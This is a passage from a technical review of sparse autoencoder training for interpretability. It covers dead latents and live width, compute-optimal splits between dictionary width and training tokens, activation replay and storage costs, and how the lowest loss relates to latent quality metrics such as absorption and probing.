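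Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the initial death rate. It explains why the same settings gave almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72 percent on AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure. Simon and colleagues could train an SAE without dead latents on every language model they tried, so a large offset is mainly a problem for protein and vision models.

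Activations that vary along few directions cause similar trouble, because latents that point in other directions rarely activate. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found that attention outputs effectively use about 60 percent of their dimensions, compared with about 90 percent for the residual stream. In public dictionaries for Llama-3.1 8B, the sites with fewer effective dimensions had more dead latents. Wang and colleagues leave the causal mechanism open, and effective dimension can't be the whole explanation. In dictionaries with 65,536 latents and k = 32, they found that 17 percent of latents were dead in the residual stream at layer 7, 61 percent at layer 15 and 1 percent at layer 23, although those layers' effective dimensions differ by less than 2 percent.

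Other latents die during training. An L1 penalty pushes a latent down whenever it activates, and Anthropic suggested in February 2024 that this kills many latents before they learn a useful direction. High learning rates can also kill initially active latents. The Adam optimiser adds to the risk because it keeps applying old gradients to a latent that has stopped activating, which can lead to an oversized update when the latent next activates.

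Width makes death more likely because more latents compete for the same k places and the most common features are already taken. Wang and colleagues trained a grid of TopK dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, the layer that Koriagin and colleagues used for their loss surface. The last column of the table gives the power of total width n at which live width grew:

| Active latents (k) | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents | Live width grew as |
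|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 27% dead, 12,000 live | 46% dead, 17,800 live | 61% dead, 25,300 live | n^0.54 |
| 64 | 2% dead, 16,100 live | 8% dead, 30,200 live | 19% dead, 53,200 live | n^0.86 |
| 128 | 0.1% dead, 16,400 live | 0.1% dead, 32,700 live | 0.4% dead, 65,200 live | n^1.00 |

Small differences in set-up can greatly change the share of latents that are dead. For attention outputs at the same layer, with 32,768 latents, the share is 55 percent at k = 64 in this grid but 37 percent at k = 60 in another experiment in the same paper.

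### Dead or merely rare

If a latent activates on a fraction f of tokens, independently from token to token, the chance that it doesn't activate in W tokens is about e^(−f·W). With the usual ten-million-token window, a latent that activates once in 100 million tokens has a 90 percent chance of being counted as dead. A window would need about 460 million tokens to have a 99 percent chance of including at least one activation. Even that is probably too short, because real activations come in clusters. For example, a document about a bridge mentions it many times.

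Other definitions give different counts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives an activation rate below 0.01 percent as an example threshold and adds that the threshold should adapt to the setting. This is necessary because the average activation rate in a TopK dictionary is k/n. At k = 32, that rate falls below 0.01 percent once there are more than 320,000 latents, so the average latent in a million-latent dictionary would count as dead.

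Rare latents and dead ones call for different responses, because a rare latent may be capturing an uncommon feature, which is what a wide dictionary is for. Running the finished dictionary over more text separates the two, since rare latents eventually activate.

### Live width in the Claude 3 Sonnet runs

Templeton and colleagues used the ten-million-token window for their three dictionaries. Their dead shares imply these live widths:

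| Total latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

Total width grew 32-fold and live width 11.4-fold, so live width grew as total width to the power ln 11.4 / ln 32, or 0.70. The exponent is also 0.70 for each step separately, from one million to four million latents and from four million to 34 million. The largest dictionary has 29 million more latents than the middle one but only 9 million more live ones. Differences in training length between the three runs may account for part of the slower growth in live width.

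Some of the 65 percent may be rare rather than dead. Concept frequency tracked live width in these dictionaries, so a dictionary with 34 million live latents would include some that activate only about once in 34 million tokens, each with a 74 percent chance of missing the window. But rarity is unlikely to account for most of the gap, because Gao and colleagues used the same window for their GPT-4 dictionary of 16 million latents and counted only 7 percent dead.

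A month before the Claude 3 Sonnet results, Anthropic had reported that less than 1 percent of latents were dead at the end of training. Its published results came from dictionaries of 131,072 latents trained on small models, though it mentioned going up to single-digit millions without problems. Templeton and colleagues followed the same recipe, and more than a third of their four million latents died. One possible cause, which Anthropic had already noted, is that reconstruction error at initialisation grew with width and might cause trouble in sufficiently wide dictionaries. A low share of dead latents in a pilot study is therefore weak evidence that a much wider dictionary on a larger model will also have few.

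### What death does to the fitted split

Suppose that the surface Koriagin and colleagues fitted to Llama-3.1 8B describes live latents, and that the dead shares for k = 32 in Wang and colleagues' grid hold at every training length. Three ways of spending about 10^18 operations would then compare like this:

| Latents | Training tokens | Live latents | EV if all latents were live | EV with the dead latents |
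|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 1.28 billion | 12,000 | 0.661 | 0.647 |
| 32,768 | 640 million | 17,800 | 0.680 | 0.659 |
| 65,536 | 320 million | 25,300 | 0.689 | 0.664 |

The wider, shorter run still does better each time, but dead latents reduce the gain. Going from 16,384 to 32,768 latents gains over a third less than it would if every latent were live, and going on to 65,536 gains only about half as much.

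Dead latents make the loss appear to fall too slowly with width when a formula is fitted to total width n. If the number of live latents m grows as n^s, a loss term A·m^(−a) is proportional to n^(−a·s). With s = 0.70, as in the Claude 3 Sonnet runs, and a = 0.486, the Llama width exponent, the fitted exponent would be only 0.34.

Dead latents lower α, which raises the width exponent p = β/(α+β) from 0.50 to 0.58 in this example. The higher exponent means only that the best width grows faster with compute once latents are dying. By then, the best width is already smaller than it would be without dead latents, so a higher p alone doesn't justify a wider dictionary.

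Suppose every latent is live up to a width n₀, and live width grows as n^0.70 beyond it. At n₀, the return on extra width drops by 30 percent, while the return on extra tokens stays the same. With the Llama exponents, the best width stays at n₀ until compute has roughly doubled, and all the additional compute goes into tokens. By then, the best dictionary is 31 percent narrower than it would be if no latents died, and it trains on 1.45 times as many tokens.

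After that, the best total width grows faster than it would without deaths, because the missing latents leave a large error that only more width can reduce. It reaches the width that would be best without deaths at about 12 times n₀, and exceeds it above that. If the loss falls more slowly with width, this crossover comes much later. With an exponent of 0.16, OpenAI's value for converged GPT-4 dictionaries at k = 32, it comes only beyond 1,000 times n₀. Dead latents therefore shift the optimum towards narrower dictionaries and longer runs over most practical ranges.

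If deaths begin partway through the range of a sweep, they make the optimum narrower only at the larger budgets, so the fitted p is too low. If the best width at the top of a 100-fold range of budgets is too small by a factor of 1.45, p falls by about 0.08. A sweep that stays entirely below n₀ measures p correctly, but extrapolating from it may give a width at which the recipe no longer prevents latents from dying.

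Training length adds to the distortion, because dead latents can revive. In Simon and colleagues' experiments on synthetic activations with γ = 20, latents that had lost the competition for the top k revived within about 200,000 steps, whereas the shortest runs behind the Llama surface had only 31,250 steps. When short runs stop before their latents revive, the fitted benefit of longer training includes a gain that a better initialisation might have provided from the start. If live width grows as n^s·T^u, the net advantage of trading tokens for width is proportional to s − u instead of s, so the best dictionary is even narrower.

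### Total width or live width

One apparent solution is to replace total width with live width in the fit. Whether that helps depends on what the researcher wants to know. Continuing the same example, with s = 0.70 and the Llama exponents, three reasonable procedures give three different exponents:

| Procedure | Question it answers | Width exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the loss against total width | How wide should the dictionary be with this recipe? | 0.58 |
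| Record the live width of the best run at each budget | How many live latents does a budget buy with this recipe? | 0.41 |
| Fit the loss against live width, then assume every latent will be live | How wide should it be with a recipe that prevents deaths? | 0.50 |

In all three fits, compute is calculated from total width. Someone who will use the same recipe for the final run needs the first row. That run will have dead latents too, so live width is the wrong number to enter as the dictionary size. The exponents for width and tokens should add up to one, but in the second row they add up to 0.83, with tokens growing as compute to the power 0.42. The missing 0.17 reflects compute used on latents that died.

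The last row assumes that a live latent reduces the error equally under any training recipe, which Wang and colleagues' results contradict. They trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on attention outputs with k = 50. Plain TopK left 16,600 latents live and reached a normalised MSE of 0.334. OpenAI's auxiliary loss kept all but 55 latents alive but only lowered the error to 0.322. A different initialisation kept all but four alive and reached 0.317. The two remedies produced nearly the same live width, but the initialisation lowered the error about one and a half times as much. Many revived latents evidently reduce the error very little, so calculations based on live width may overstate how much loss dead latents cause.

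A better recipe can change how much width helps, as well as how many latents stay alive. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs on ESM3, a protein model with severe outliers, and counted how many of 187 known biological concepts each dictionary captured. With the standard recipe, going from the narrowest dictionary (2,048 latents) to the widest (8,192) raised the count from 61 to 73. When they removed the activation mean, the same increase raised it from 100 to 127. An allocation fitted to the standard runs would have underestimated the benefit of width for anyone who later removed the mean.

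### Remedies and what they cost

Anthropic's early remedy was resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new weights that point towards inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. Resampling takes little compute, but it adds hyperparameters, and latents resampled late in training have less time to learn. Anthropic next tried ghost gradients, which give dead latents a gradient by computing a separate reconstruction from them. It found these a big improvement for one-layer models but saw little difference in initial experiments on larger ones. By April 2024 Anthropic had dropped both methods, because few latents were dying and neither had lowered the loss.

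Tied initialisation costs nothing. The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, so each latent initially detects the same direction that it writes, and training can then move the two apart. Gao and colleagues combine this with an auxiliary loss called AuxK. They take the error of the main reconstruction, e = x − x̂, and have the dead latents predict it. Only the most strongly responding dead latents take part, typically 512 of them, and their prediction is ê. The full loss is:

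‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32)·‖e − ê‖²

AuxK trains dead latents, which otherwise get no gradient, to reconstruct what the live ones miss. It adds only about 10 percent to the compute because it reuses the encoder's forward pass. On OpenAI's compute curve, using that extra 10 percent for ordinary training instead would lower the reducible loss by only 0.8 percent. Without remedies, up to 90 percent of latents died in Gao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 small. If the surviving tenth worked like a dictionary a tenth as wide, the part of the converged loss that shrinks with width would be about 45 percent higher, assuming an exponent of 0.16.

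AuxK can't revive every dead latent. It applies ReLU to them first, so those whose input is always negative still get no gradient. On ESM3, AuxK cut the share of dead latents from about 75 percent to 25 percent, but no further. Simon and colleagues recommend starting the SAE's bias at the geometric median of the activations, a robust kind of average. This removes the offset without adding compute to each training step, and it left almost no dead latents. Gao and colleagues had already used the same starting point.

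Anthropic's January 2025 recipe sets each latent's encoder bias so that the latent initially activates on a fraction 10,000/n of tokens. It also adds a small penalty on latents that don't activate, which Anthropic found extremely helpful. *Aligned Training* (2026) instead constrains the weights during training, and reports almost no dead latents on two small language models without resampling or an auxiliary loss.

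Wang and colleagues propose Active Subspace Initialization for activations that occupy few directions, in a paper first titled *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces*. They rank directions by how much the activations vary along them, keep the top 768 of 4,096, and project every latent's starting direction onto those. In a dictionary of a million latents trained on attention outputs from Llama-3.1 8B, the method helped reduce dead latents from 87 percent to under 1 percent.

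That result also required Wang and colleagues to replace Adam with SparseAdam, which updates a latent only when it has a gradient. With the initialisation alone, their widest dictionaries had more dead latents than with AuxK, but still a lower error. The initialisation made little difference on the residual stream, where most scaling studies train. It also made little difference when training began with many active latents and gradually reduced the number, as Anthropic's 2025 recipe does.

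Researchers should use the same remedy for dead latents, at the same settings, in both the sweep and the final run. Adding it only after the sweep changes both the number of live latents and how much extra latents help.

### Telling death from a shortage of data

A latent can also be inactive because the data contains too few examples for it to learn from. Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, trained TopK dictionaries on 50,000 gradient vectors from an image generator, all for the concept "monster". They kept k at 32 and counted a latent as active if at least one of the 50,000 vectors selected it:

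| Latents | Active latents | Share active | Average selections per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,497 | 73% | 781 |
| 8,192 | 3,151 | 38% | 195 |
| 32,768 | 6,523 | 20% | 49 |
| 65,536 | 9,228 | 14% | 24 |

The last column divides the 1.6 million available selections by the number of latents. Across the whole range, increasing the width 32 times gave about six times as many active latents. A shortage of examples could plausibly explain the unused latents at a width of 65,536, where the average latent could be active only 24 times in one pass through the data. But it doesn't explain the results at 2,048 latents well, since 27 percent were unused even though the average latent could have been active 781 times. Those latents probably either died for one of the usual reasons or were unnecessary because the gradients for a single concept vary in too few directions. The experiment changed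 only the width, so it can't show how many of the unused latents more data would have activated.

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, also varied the amount of data. They trained on activations from GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. The layer they studied had 2.39 billion activation vectors available, and they used each at most once. Their dictionaries had 2,048 to 16,384 latents, with between 16 and 256 active at a time. They trained all of them with OpenAI's auxiliary loss and counted a latent as dead after five million vectors without activating.

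The share of live latents generally rose during training. The data needed to reach 90 percent live followed an approximate power law in k, and sparser and wider dictionaries needed more. Some of the sparsest never reached 90 percent, even with a large amount of data. For the sparser dictionaries, width had no measurable effect on the final loss. MacMillan and Ouellette point out that this may be because too many latents were still dead. A scaling law fitted to those runs would have shown no benefit from adding latents.

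More fresh data also means more optimiser steps, so the weather study doesn't show which revived the latents. Extra passes over the same data would help separate the two, because they add steps without adding examples. Two experiments in *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) are similarly ambiguous, because they differ in both layer and training length. After 50 million tokens on layer 27 of the language model Qwen3-8B, 77 percent of latents were dead, and tripling the width raised this to 89 percent. After 500 million tokens on layer 18, a dictionary of 65,536 latents had no dead ones.

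A practical safeguard in a sweep is to log the number of live latents several times during each run, always using the same window. If that number is still rising when the short runs end, some of the apparent benefit of extra tokens comes from latents reviving.

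## Storing, replaying and paying for activations

An SAE that trains on T activation vectors can reuse some of them, by storing a buffer of U different activations and going through it T/U times. Practice has varied a lot. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes one to three passes over 5 to 50 million activations. Gao and colleagues trained their baseline ReLU autoencoders for GPT-2 small on eight passes of 6.4 billion tokens.

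Replay is attractive because activations take up a lot of space. According to *Llama Scope* (2024), a token of text takes 2 bytes, but its activation vector in Llama-3.1 8B takes about 8,000 bytes. Storing 1.28 billion of these vectors takes 9.54 TiB.

Replay can't add a feature that is missing from the buffer. If a feature occurs on each token with probability p, and the samples are independent, a buffer of U activations misses it with probability (1 − p)^U, or about e^(−pU) for small p. A feature that occurs once in ten million tokens has a 14 percent chance of being absent from a buffer of 20 million. On average, the buffer contains two examples of it, and over 64 passes the SAE trains on those same examples 64 times. Real activations are also correlated within a document, so a buffer filled from a few long documents would miss more features.

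### How many fresh activations a dictionary needs

Koriagin and colleagues measured how large the buffer has to be. For each of the twelve combinations of width and T in their Llama grid, they kept the number of presentations fixed and reduced the unique share in steps from 1 to 1/128.

Very small buffers lowered explained variance considerably. With 128 passes over a million unique activations, a dictionary of 16,384 latents reached 0.580, compared with 0.639 on fresh data, and one of 65,536 latents reached 0.586, compared with 0.665. Quadrupling the width therefore gained 0.026 with fresh data but only 0.006 with the small buffer.

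Explained variance then levelled off well before every activation was fresh. The table gives the smallest tested buffer that came within 0.005 of the best result for the same width and number of presentations:

| Latents | 128 million presentations | 640 million | 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 8 million | 20 million | 20 million |
| 32,768 | 16 million | 40 million | 40 million |
| 65,536 | 16 million | 80 million | 80 million |
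| 131,072 | 16 million | 80 million | 160 million |

At 1.28 billion presentations, the narrowest dictionary needs 153 GiB of storage instead of 9.54 TiB, a 64-fold reduction, and the widest needs 1.19 TiB, an 8-fold reduction.

In the last column, the buffer grows in proportion to width, at about 1,220 unique activations per latent. The tested sizes double at each step, so the true thresholds could grow as any power of width between about 0.67 and 1.33. These thresholds more likely depend on the variety of examples in the buffer than on whether a feature appears there at all. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the rarest concepts with their own latents appeared about once every N tokens, where N is the number of live latents. If the same holds here, such a concept appears roughly 1,200 times in the buffer.

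Features much rarer than that hardly affect explained variance, so this test can't show whether the buffer contains enough examples of them. A rare feature needs a minimum number of examples among the unique activations, and repeated passes don't count toward that minimum.

The tolerance of 0.005 is also large compared with the differences between splits. At equal compute, 131,072 latents beat 65,536 by only 0.008. Halving the tolerance doubled the required buffer for three of the four widths at 640 million presentations. The required buffer also depends on the source of the text. With 32,768 latents and the same number of presentations, mathematical text required 80 million unique activations and Python code required 40 million.

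A sweep that uses one small buffer for every width therefore penalises the widest dictionaries most, so the best width appears to grow more slowly with compute than it does, and the fitted p is too low. A buffer large enough for the widest dictionary avoids this.

Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, compared latents instead of explained variance. He trained dictionaries of 12,288 latents on GPT-2 small from different random starts and counted how many latents recurred across runs. With about five passes over 20 million activations, 33.3 percent recurred, compared with 33.4 percent on fresh text. But the count includes only latents active on more than 0.1 percent of tokens, so it leaves out the rare ones that replay is most likely to harm.

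### Effective tokens

Koriagin and colleagues convert replayed activations into an equivalent number of fresh ones. They adapt a formula from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, which assumes that the value of each further pass decays exponentially. With R = T/U − 1, the number of repeats after the first pass:

T_eff = U · [1 + R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

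The repetition scale R* is the number of repeats after which another pass is worth about 37 percent as much as fresh data. When R is much smaller than R*, T_eff is nearly T. As R grows, T_eff approaches U·(1 + R*). T_eff replaces T in the fitted surface.

For the Llama dictionaries, the repetition scale falls with width:

R* = 103.3 · n^(−0.526), with n in thousands

This gives about 24 passes for 16,384 latents and about 8 for 131,072. For the narrowest dictionary, 64 passes over 20 million activations are then equivalent to one pass over about 460 million fresh activations. For the widest, 8 passes over 160 million are equivalent to one pass over about 900 million.

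The formula reproduces the results for the million-activation buffers to within 0.001, but it somewhat overestimates the loss from moderate replay. It predicts that the narrowest dictionary loses 0.009 with the 20-million buffer, whereas the measured loss was at most 0.005. In six of the twelve configurations, the formula gives a buffer one step larger than the measurements show is necessary.

The decline of R* with width is less certain outside the grid. At a million latents, the formula gives an R* of only 2.7. But R* is the only part of the surface where width and data interact, so it may partly reflect wide dictionaries' general need for longer training.

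Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that larger language models tolerate fewer passes over a fixed amount of unique text, but that the best number of passes barely changes when unique text grows with the model. The SAE grid used the same buffer sizes for every width at a given T, so the formula may underestimate how much replay a million-latent dictionary would tolerate with a proportionally larger buffer.

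An effective-token formula also can't describe a run in which replaying the buffer gives a worse result than a single pass. Chai and Xiong found that this happened in about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check, mostly under heavy repetition. They also found that repeating one portion of the data several times before moving on to the next gave a higher loss than spreading the same number of repeats over the whole run. If SAEs behave similarly, it is safer to go through the entire buffer on each pass and reshuffle it between passes.

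### Adding the cost of the subject model

The training compute formula 12·n·d·T leaves out the compute needed to produce the activations. Templeton and colleagues also counted compute as latents times steps, so their scaling trends describe the split between dictionary width and training tokens when producing activations adds no compute.

Suppose that producing one activation takes g operations and training the SAE on it takes c·n, where c is 12·d for dense training. If every activation is fresh, the budget is:

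C = T · (g + c·n)

Making the dictionary 1 percent wider raises the cost per token by only c·n/(g + c·n) percent, because g stays the same. The number of tokens has to fall by that percentage. On the fitted surface, the gain from width equals the loss from shorter training when:

α·A·n^(−α) = β·B·T^(−β) · c·n/(g + c·n)

The last factor is the share of compute that goes into training the SAE. Call it φ. When activations are free, φ is 1 and the condition is the original one. When φ is smaller, extra width costs fewer tokens, so the optimum moves towards a wider dictionary and a shorter run. If n₀ and T₀ are the best width and token count for the same budget with free activations, the new ones are:

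n = n₀ · φ^(−s)

T = T₀ · φ^(1+s), where s = (1 − β)/(α + β)

The best width rises as long as β is below 1. With the published Llama exponents, s is 0.54. Refitting to the twelve runs without replay gives exponents of about 0.61 and 0.97, which lower s to 0.02, so training on fewer tokens offsets nearly all the compute used to produce activations. It is therefore clearer that the best width rises than by how much.

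A forward pass to the middle of an 8-billion-parameter model uses about 4 billion weights, at two operations each per token, so g is about 8×10^9. Dense SAE training at d = 4,096 takes 49,152 operations per latent per token, so it matches the forward pass at about 160,000 latents. OpenAI's sparse kernels reduce training compute by up to a factor of six, which can move the crossover to almost a million latents. Below the crossover, running the subject model takes more compute than training the SAE.

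Counting the compute used to produce activations changes the comparison between runs in the Llama grid. Without it, training 16,384 latents on 1.28 billion tokens takes the same compute as training 32,768 latents on 640 million. If every activation has to be produced for that run alone, the totals are about 1.1×10^19 and 6.2×10^18 operations, respectively. The wider dictionary then takes 45 percent less compute, and it still explained more of the variance.

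Producing activations can also take a lot of compute in absolute terms. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting 3 billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. At 14,000 tokens per second on each eight-GPU machine, the job takes ten machines about six hours, or 480 GPU-hours, and the compressed activations fill about 33 TB.

### How replay and sharing reduce the effect

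If a run stores its activations and makes E passes over them, the production cost per presentation falls from g to g/E. If several dictionaries train on the same activations, each pays only its share of g. The table gives the best split of 10^18 operations per dictionary on the published Llama surface, with dense training, using effective tokens for the replayed runs:

| Source of activations | Latents | Presentations | Unique activations | Fitted EV |
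|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 102,000 | 199 million | 199 million | 0.690 |
| Fresh, for one dictionary | 152,000 | 65 million | 65 million | 0.671 |
| Four passes, for one dictionary | 105,000 | 140 million | 35 million | 0.682 |
| Eight passes, for one dictionary | 88,000 | 188 million | 24 million | 0.681 |
| Fresh, shared by twelve dictionaries | 109,000 | 166 million | 166 million | 0.688 |

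Spending part of the compute budget on fresh activations lowers the fitted explained variance by 0.019. Choosing the wrong width matters much less, because keeping 102,000 latents in that case would lose only another 0.001. Replaying or sharing activations is therefore a better response than widening the dictionary. The row for fresh activations is the least reliable, because its 65 million tokens are about half as many as in the shortest run in the grid, and the fitted surface overestimates how well wide dictionaries do on short runs.

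Replay removes the advantage for width because wider dictionaries need larger buffers. At 1.28 billion presentations, the number of passes that kept explained variance within 0.005 of the best fell from 64 for the narrowest dictionary to 8 for the widest. Producing the buffer then adds about 16 percent to the training compute at every width. Extra passes do not require a larger buffer, so the best split shifts slightly towards longer training. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running times, so these savings are in operations only.

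The compute used to produce activations also changes the exponents. When activations are generated fresh for a single dictionary, raising the compute budget from 10^18 to 10^19 operations moves the best split from 152,000 latents and 65 million tokens to about 387,000 latents and 370 million tokens. Over that range, width grows as compute to the power 0.41 and tokens as compute to the power 0.76. The exponents add up to 1.16 instead of 1 because total compute is no longer proportional to n·T. As budgets grow, SAE training takes up most of the compute and the exponents return to their usual values.

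Researchers who train many dictionaries on the same layer often share activations among them. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes dictionaries of four widths and three sparsity levels at selected layers of each Gemma 3 model, so one set of residual-stream activations could serve twelve dictionaries. The widest dictionary would normally determine how many activations to produce, and the narrower ones could then train on all of them without adding to the compute needed to produce them.

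In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe servers that read activations from disk once and pass them to several training runs. Training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B requires reading more than 1 GiB per second from disk to keep the processors busy. Their 8 billion activations from one site in that model took up about 100 TiB. Even so, they calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than producing them again. They would instead produce activations during training if disk space or reading speed were limited, or if they knew every training setting in advance.

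Compression makes room for more unique activations. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, combined 8-bit rounding with ordinary file compression and reduced a cache for 300 million tokens from about 20 TB to around 4 TB. (They were training cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that need activations from every layer.)

Rounding to 4 bits is riskier. When Yeung gave each token's vector a single scale and rounded it to 4 bits, a dictionary trained on the result recovered only 15.6 percent of the original latents, fewer than the 23.0 percent that recurred when the random seed changed. Standardising each dimension before rounding raised the figure to 38.0 percent with the same file size. This format holds almost four times as much text as 16-bit storage in the same space. Reconstruction error is a poor test of 4-bit formats, because it barely differed between the better ones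 and 16-bit storage, even though 16-bit storage preserved 60.6 percent of the latents.

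## Whether the lowest loss gives the best latents

A dictionary with the lowest loss for its compute may still have worse latents than one with a higher loss, which was OpenAI's objection to compute-optimal training. Several groups have since scored dictionaries of different widths and training lengths on other measures. Many use tests from SAEBench, a standard evaluation suite for sparse autoencoders:

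- Sparse probing trains a simple classifier on one to five latents to detect a concept, such as positive sentiment.
- Automated interpretability has a language model describe a latent from examples, and measures how well the description predicts where else the latent activates.
- Absorption is how often a latent for a general concept fails to activate because a more specific latent covers the token. A latent for words starting with L, for example, may stay inactive on "lion" if "lion" has its own latent.
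- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures whether switching off a few latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue.
- RAVEL measures whether an edit to the latents can change one attribute and leave others alone.
- Unlearning measures whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of one subject without damaging the rest.

Higher scores are better on all of these except absorption.

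### Short, wide runs against long, narrow ones

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* covers four kinds of SAE and three language models, with 5 million to 500 million training tokens. For Gemma-2-2B it includes dictionaries of both 16,384 and 65,536 latents, so its scores allow a direct comparison of width with training length. The table averages them over six set-ups: BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka BatchTopK, each with about 80 and about 160 active latents per token. (In a Matryoshka dictionary, smaller groups of latents nested inside the full one also have to reconstruct the input on their own.)

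| | 16,384 latents, 50M tokens | 16,384 latents, 500M tokens | 65,536 latents, 50M tokens | 65,536 latents, 500M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative SAE compute | 1 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Probing accuracy, one latent | 0.748 | 0.756 | 0.740 | 0.736 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.812 | 0.816 | 0.812 | 0.805 |
| Absorption | 4.0% | 5.5% | 7.2% | 12.7% |
| SCR | 0.389 | 0.372 | 0.336 | 0.289 |
| RAVEL | 0.583 | 0.590 | 0.599 | 0.608 |
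| Unlearning | 0.026 | 0.046 | 0.068 | 0.134 |

The wide dictionaries trained on 50 million tokens had about 760 tokens per latent, and the narrow ones trained on 500 million had about 30,500. The wide ones used 40 percent as much compute and preserved the subject model's predictions equally well. The narrow ones had less absorption in all six set-ups and better probing accuracy in five. The wide ones did better at unlearning in four, and automated interpretability results were evenly split.

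The dictionaries trained with the most compute preserved the model's predictions best, but had the worst average scores on four of the six tests. Each set-up was run only once, so the small differences in probing and interpretability could be noise. The differences in absorption, SCR and unlearning are much larger.

Sparsity affected the descriptions more than width or tokens did. For BatchTopK and JumpReLU, reducing the number of active latents from 160 to 80 raised the automated interpretability score by 0.02 to 0.06.

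In the paper's paired tests on ReLU dictionaries, probing accuracy and interpretability also improved little after 50 million tokens. Going from 5 million to 500 million tokens raised probing accuracy by 0.018 and interpretability by 0.020. From 50 million to 500 million, the gains were 0.004 and 0.006, and neither was statistically significant.

It is unclear how many updates the shorter runs made. The paper describes a fixed number of optimisation steps and a single use of each selected activation, but these can't both be true with its fixed batch of 2,048 activations.

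The choice of tokens may matter as well as their number. At 50 million tokens, training on activations chosen to lie far apart, rather than sampled at random, raised BatchTopK's automated interpretability score by 0.025. Using ten times as many random tokens raised it by only 0.003. But dictionaries trained on the chosen activations also had fewer active latents per token, about 58 instead of 80 in one case, and sparser dictionaries score higher on this test anyway.

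### Probing over a wider range of widths

*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (chanind-goodfire, 2026) reports Goodfire's tests of twelve BatchTopK dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. They cover three widths, from 32,768 to 524,288 latents, and four budgets, from 114 million to 909 million tokens. All twelve runs stored the optimiser's running averages in 8-bit numbers to save memory.

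The probing score is an average AUROC over 113 classification tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It stayed between 0.775 and 0.792. That range of 0.017 is smaller than 0.028, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect. The widths rise in steps of four and the budgets in steps of two, so the grid contains four pairs with equal compute:

| Narrower, longer run | Wider, shorter run | Probing AUROC | Error on sequence-start tokens, relative to ordinary ones |
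|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 latents, 455M tokens | 131,072 latents, 114M tokens | 0.784 and 0.790 | 33 and 20 times |
| 32,768 latents, 909M tokens | 131,072 latents, 227M tokens | 0.785 and 0.784 | 147 and 40 times |
| 131,072 latents, 455M tokens | 524,288 latents, 114M tokens | 0.792 and 0.778 | 51 and 270 times |
| 131,072 latents, 909M tokens | 524,288 latents, 227M tokens | 0.778 and 0.780 | 568 and 304 times |

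The wider dictionary has the better probing score in two pairs and the worse one in the other two.

The last column measures reconstruction on tokens at the start of a sequence, which chanind-goodfire excluded from training. These tokens have activations about 14 times as large as those of ordinary tokens. Across the grid, the error on them ranged from 8 to 5,508 times the error on ordinary tokens, and this ratio generally grew with both width and data. At equal compute, however, the wider dictionary had the lower ratio in three of the four pairs.

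Much of this error comes from the 8-bit optimiser state. In a separate comparison at 32,768 latents, the error on these tokens was 23 times as large with the 8-bit state as with full precision. Even at full precision, making the dictionary four times as wide raised the relative error from 2.8 to 17 times. The grid has no full-precision runs, so it can't show whether longer training would also raise the error at full precision. The result measures how well a dictionary handles unusually large inputs that it never trained on. It is little evidence about rare concepts, because every sequence has a first token.

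In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained standard dictionaries of 16,384 to 524,288 latents on 50 million tokens from the same layer, with five random starts each. Making the dictionary 32 times as wide raised single-latent probing accuracy by only about 0.006 for both BatchTopK and Matryoshka.

Training length mattered just as little. At 524,288 latents, the Matryoshka dictionary was trained on 95 tokens per latent and reached an accuracy of 0.774. Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same width also reached 0.774 after training on 8 billion tokens, 160 times as many. The two differ in architecture and preprocessing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training length.

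The older results from OpenAI look more favourable to width. Gao and colleagues found that wider dictionaries for GPT-2 small generally had better probing scores, simpler explanations and narrower effects on the model's output. Their smallest dictionary has 2,048 latents, so much of the improvement may come from widths below those in the newer studies. Their probing score, which they call quite noisy, also uses the best single latent for each task, and a wider dictionary has more latents to choose from.

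### Why a better loss can increase absorption

Absorption helps an SAE reach a low loss. Suppose a token needs one latent for "starts with L" and another for "lion". If the "lion" latent's direction also includes the "starts with L" part, that latent can represent both features by itself. This frees one of the k active latents for another feature, or lowers the L1 penalty. The general latent then fails to activate on tokens where a specific latent already represents its feature. A wider dictionary has room for more specific latents, and longer training lets it learn rarer ones, so both can make these failures more common.

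The Gemma results in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* mostly fit this explanation:

| Kind of SAE | 16,384 latents, 5M tokens | 16,384 latents, 500M tokens | 65,536 latents, 5M tokens | 65,536 latents, 500M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, strongest penalty | 17% | 27% | 41% | 52% |
| BatchTopK, k = 80 | 5% | 9% | 10% | 25% |
| JumpReLU, about 80 active | 9% | 14% | 13% | 27% |
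| Matryoshka, k = 80 | 5% | 1% | 8% | 2% |

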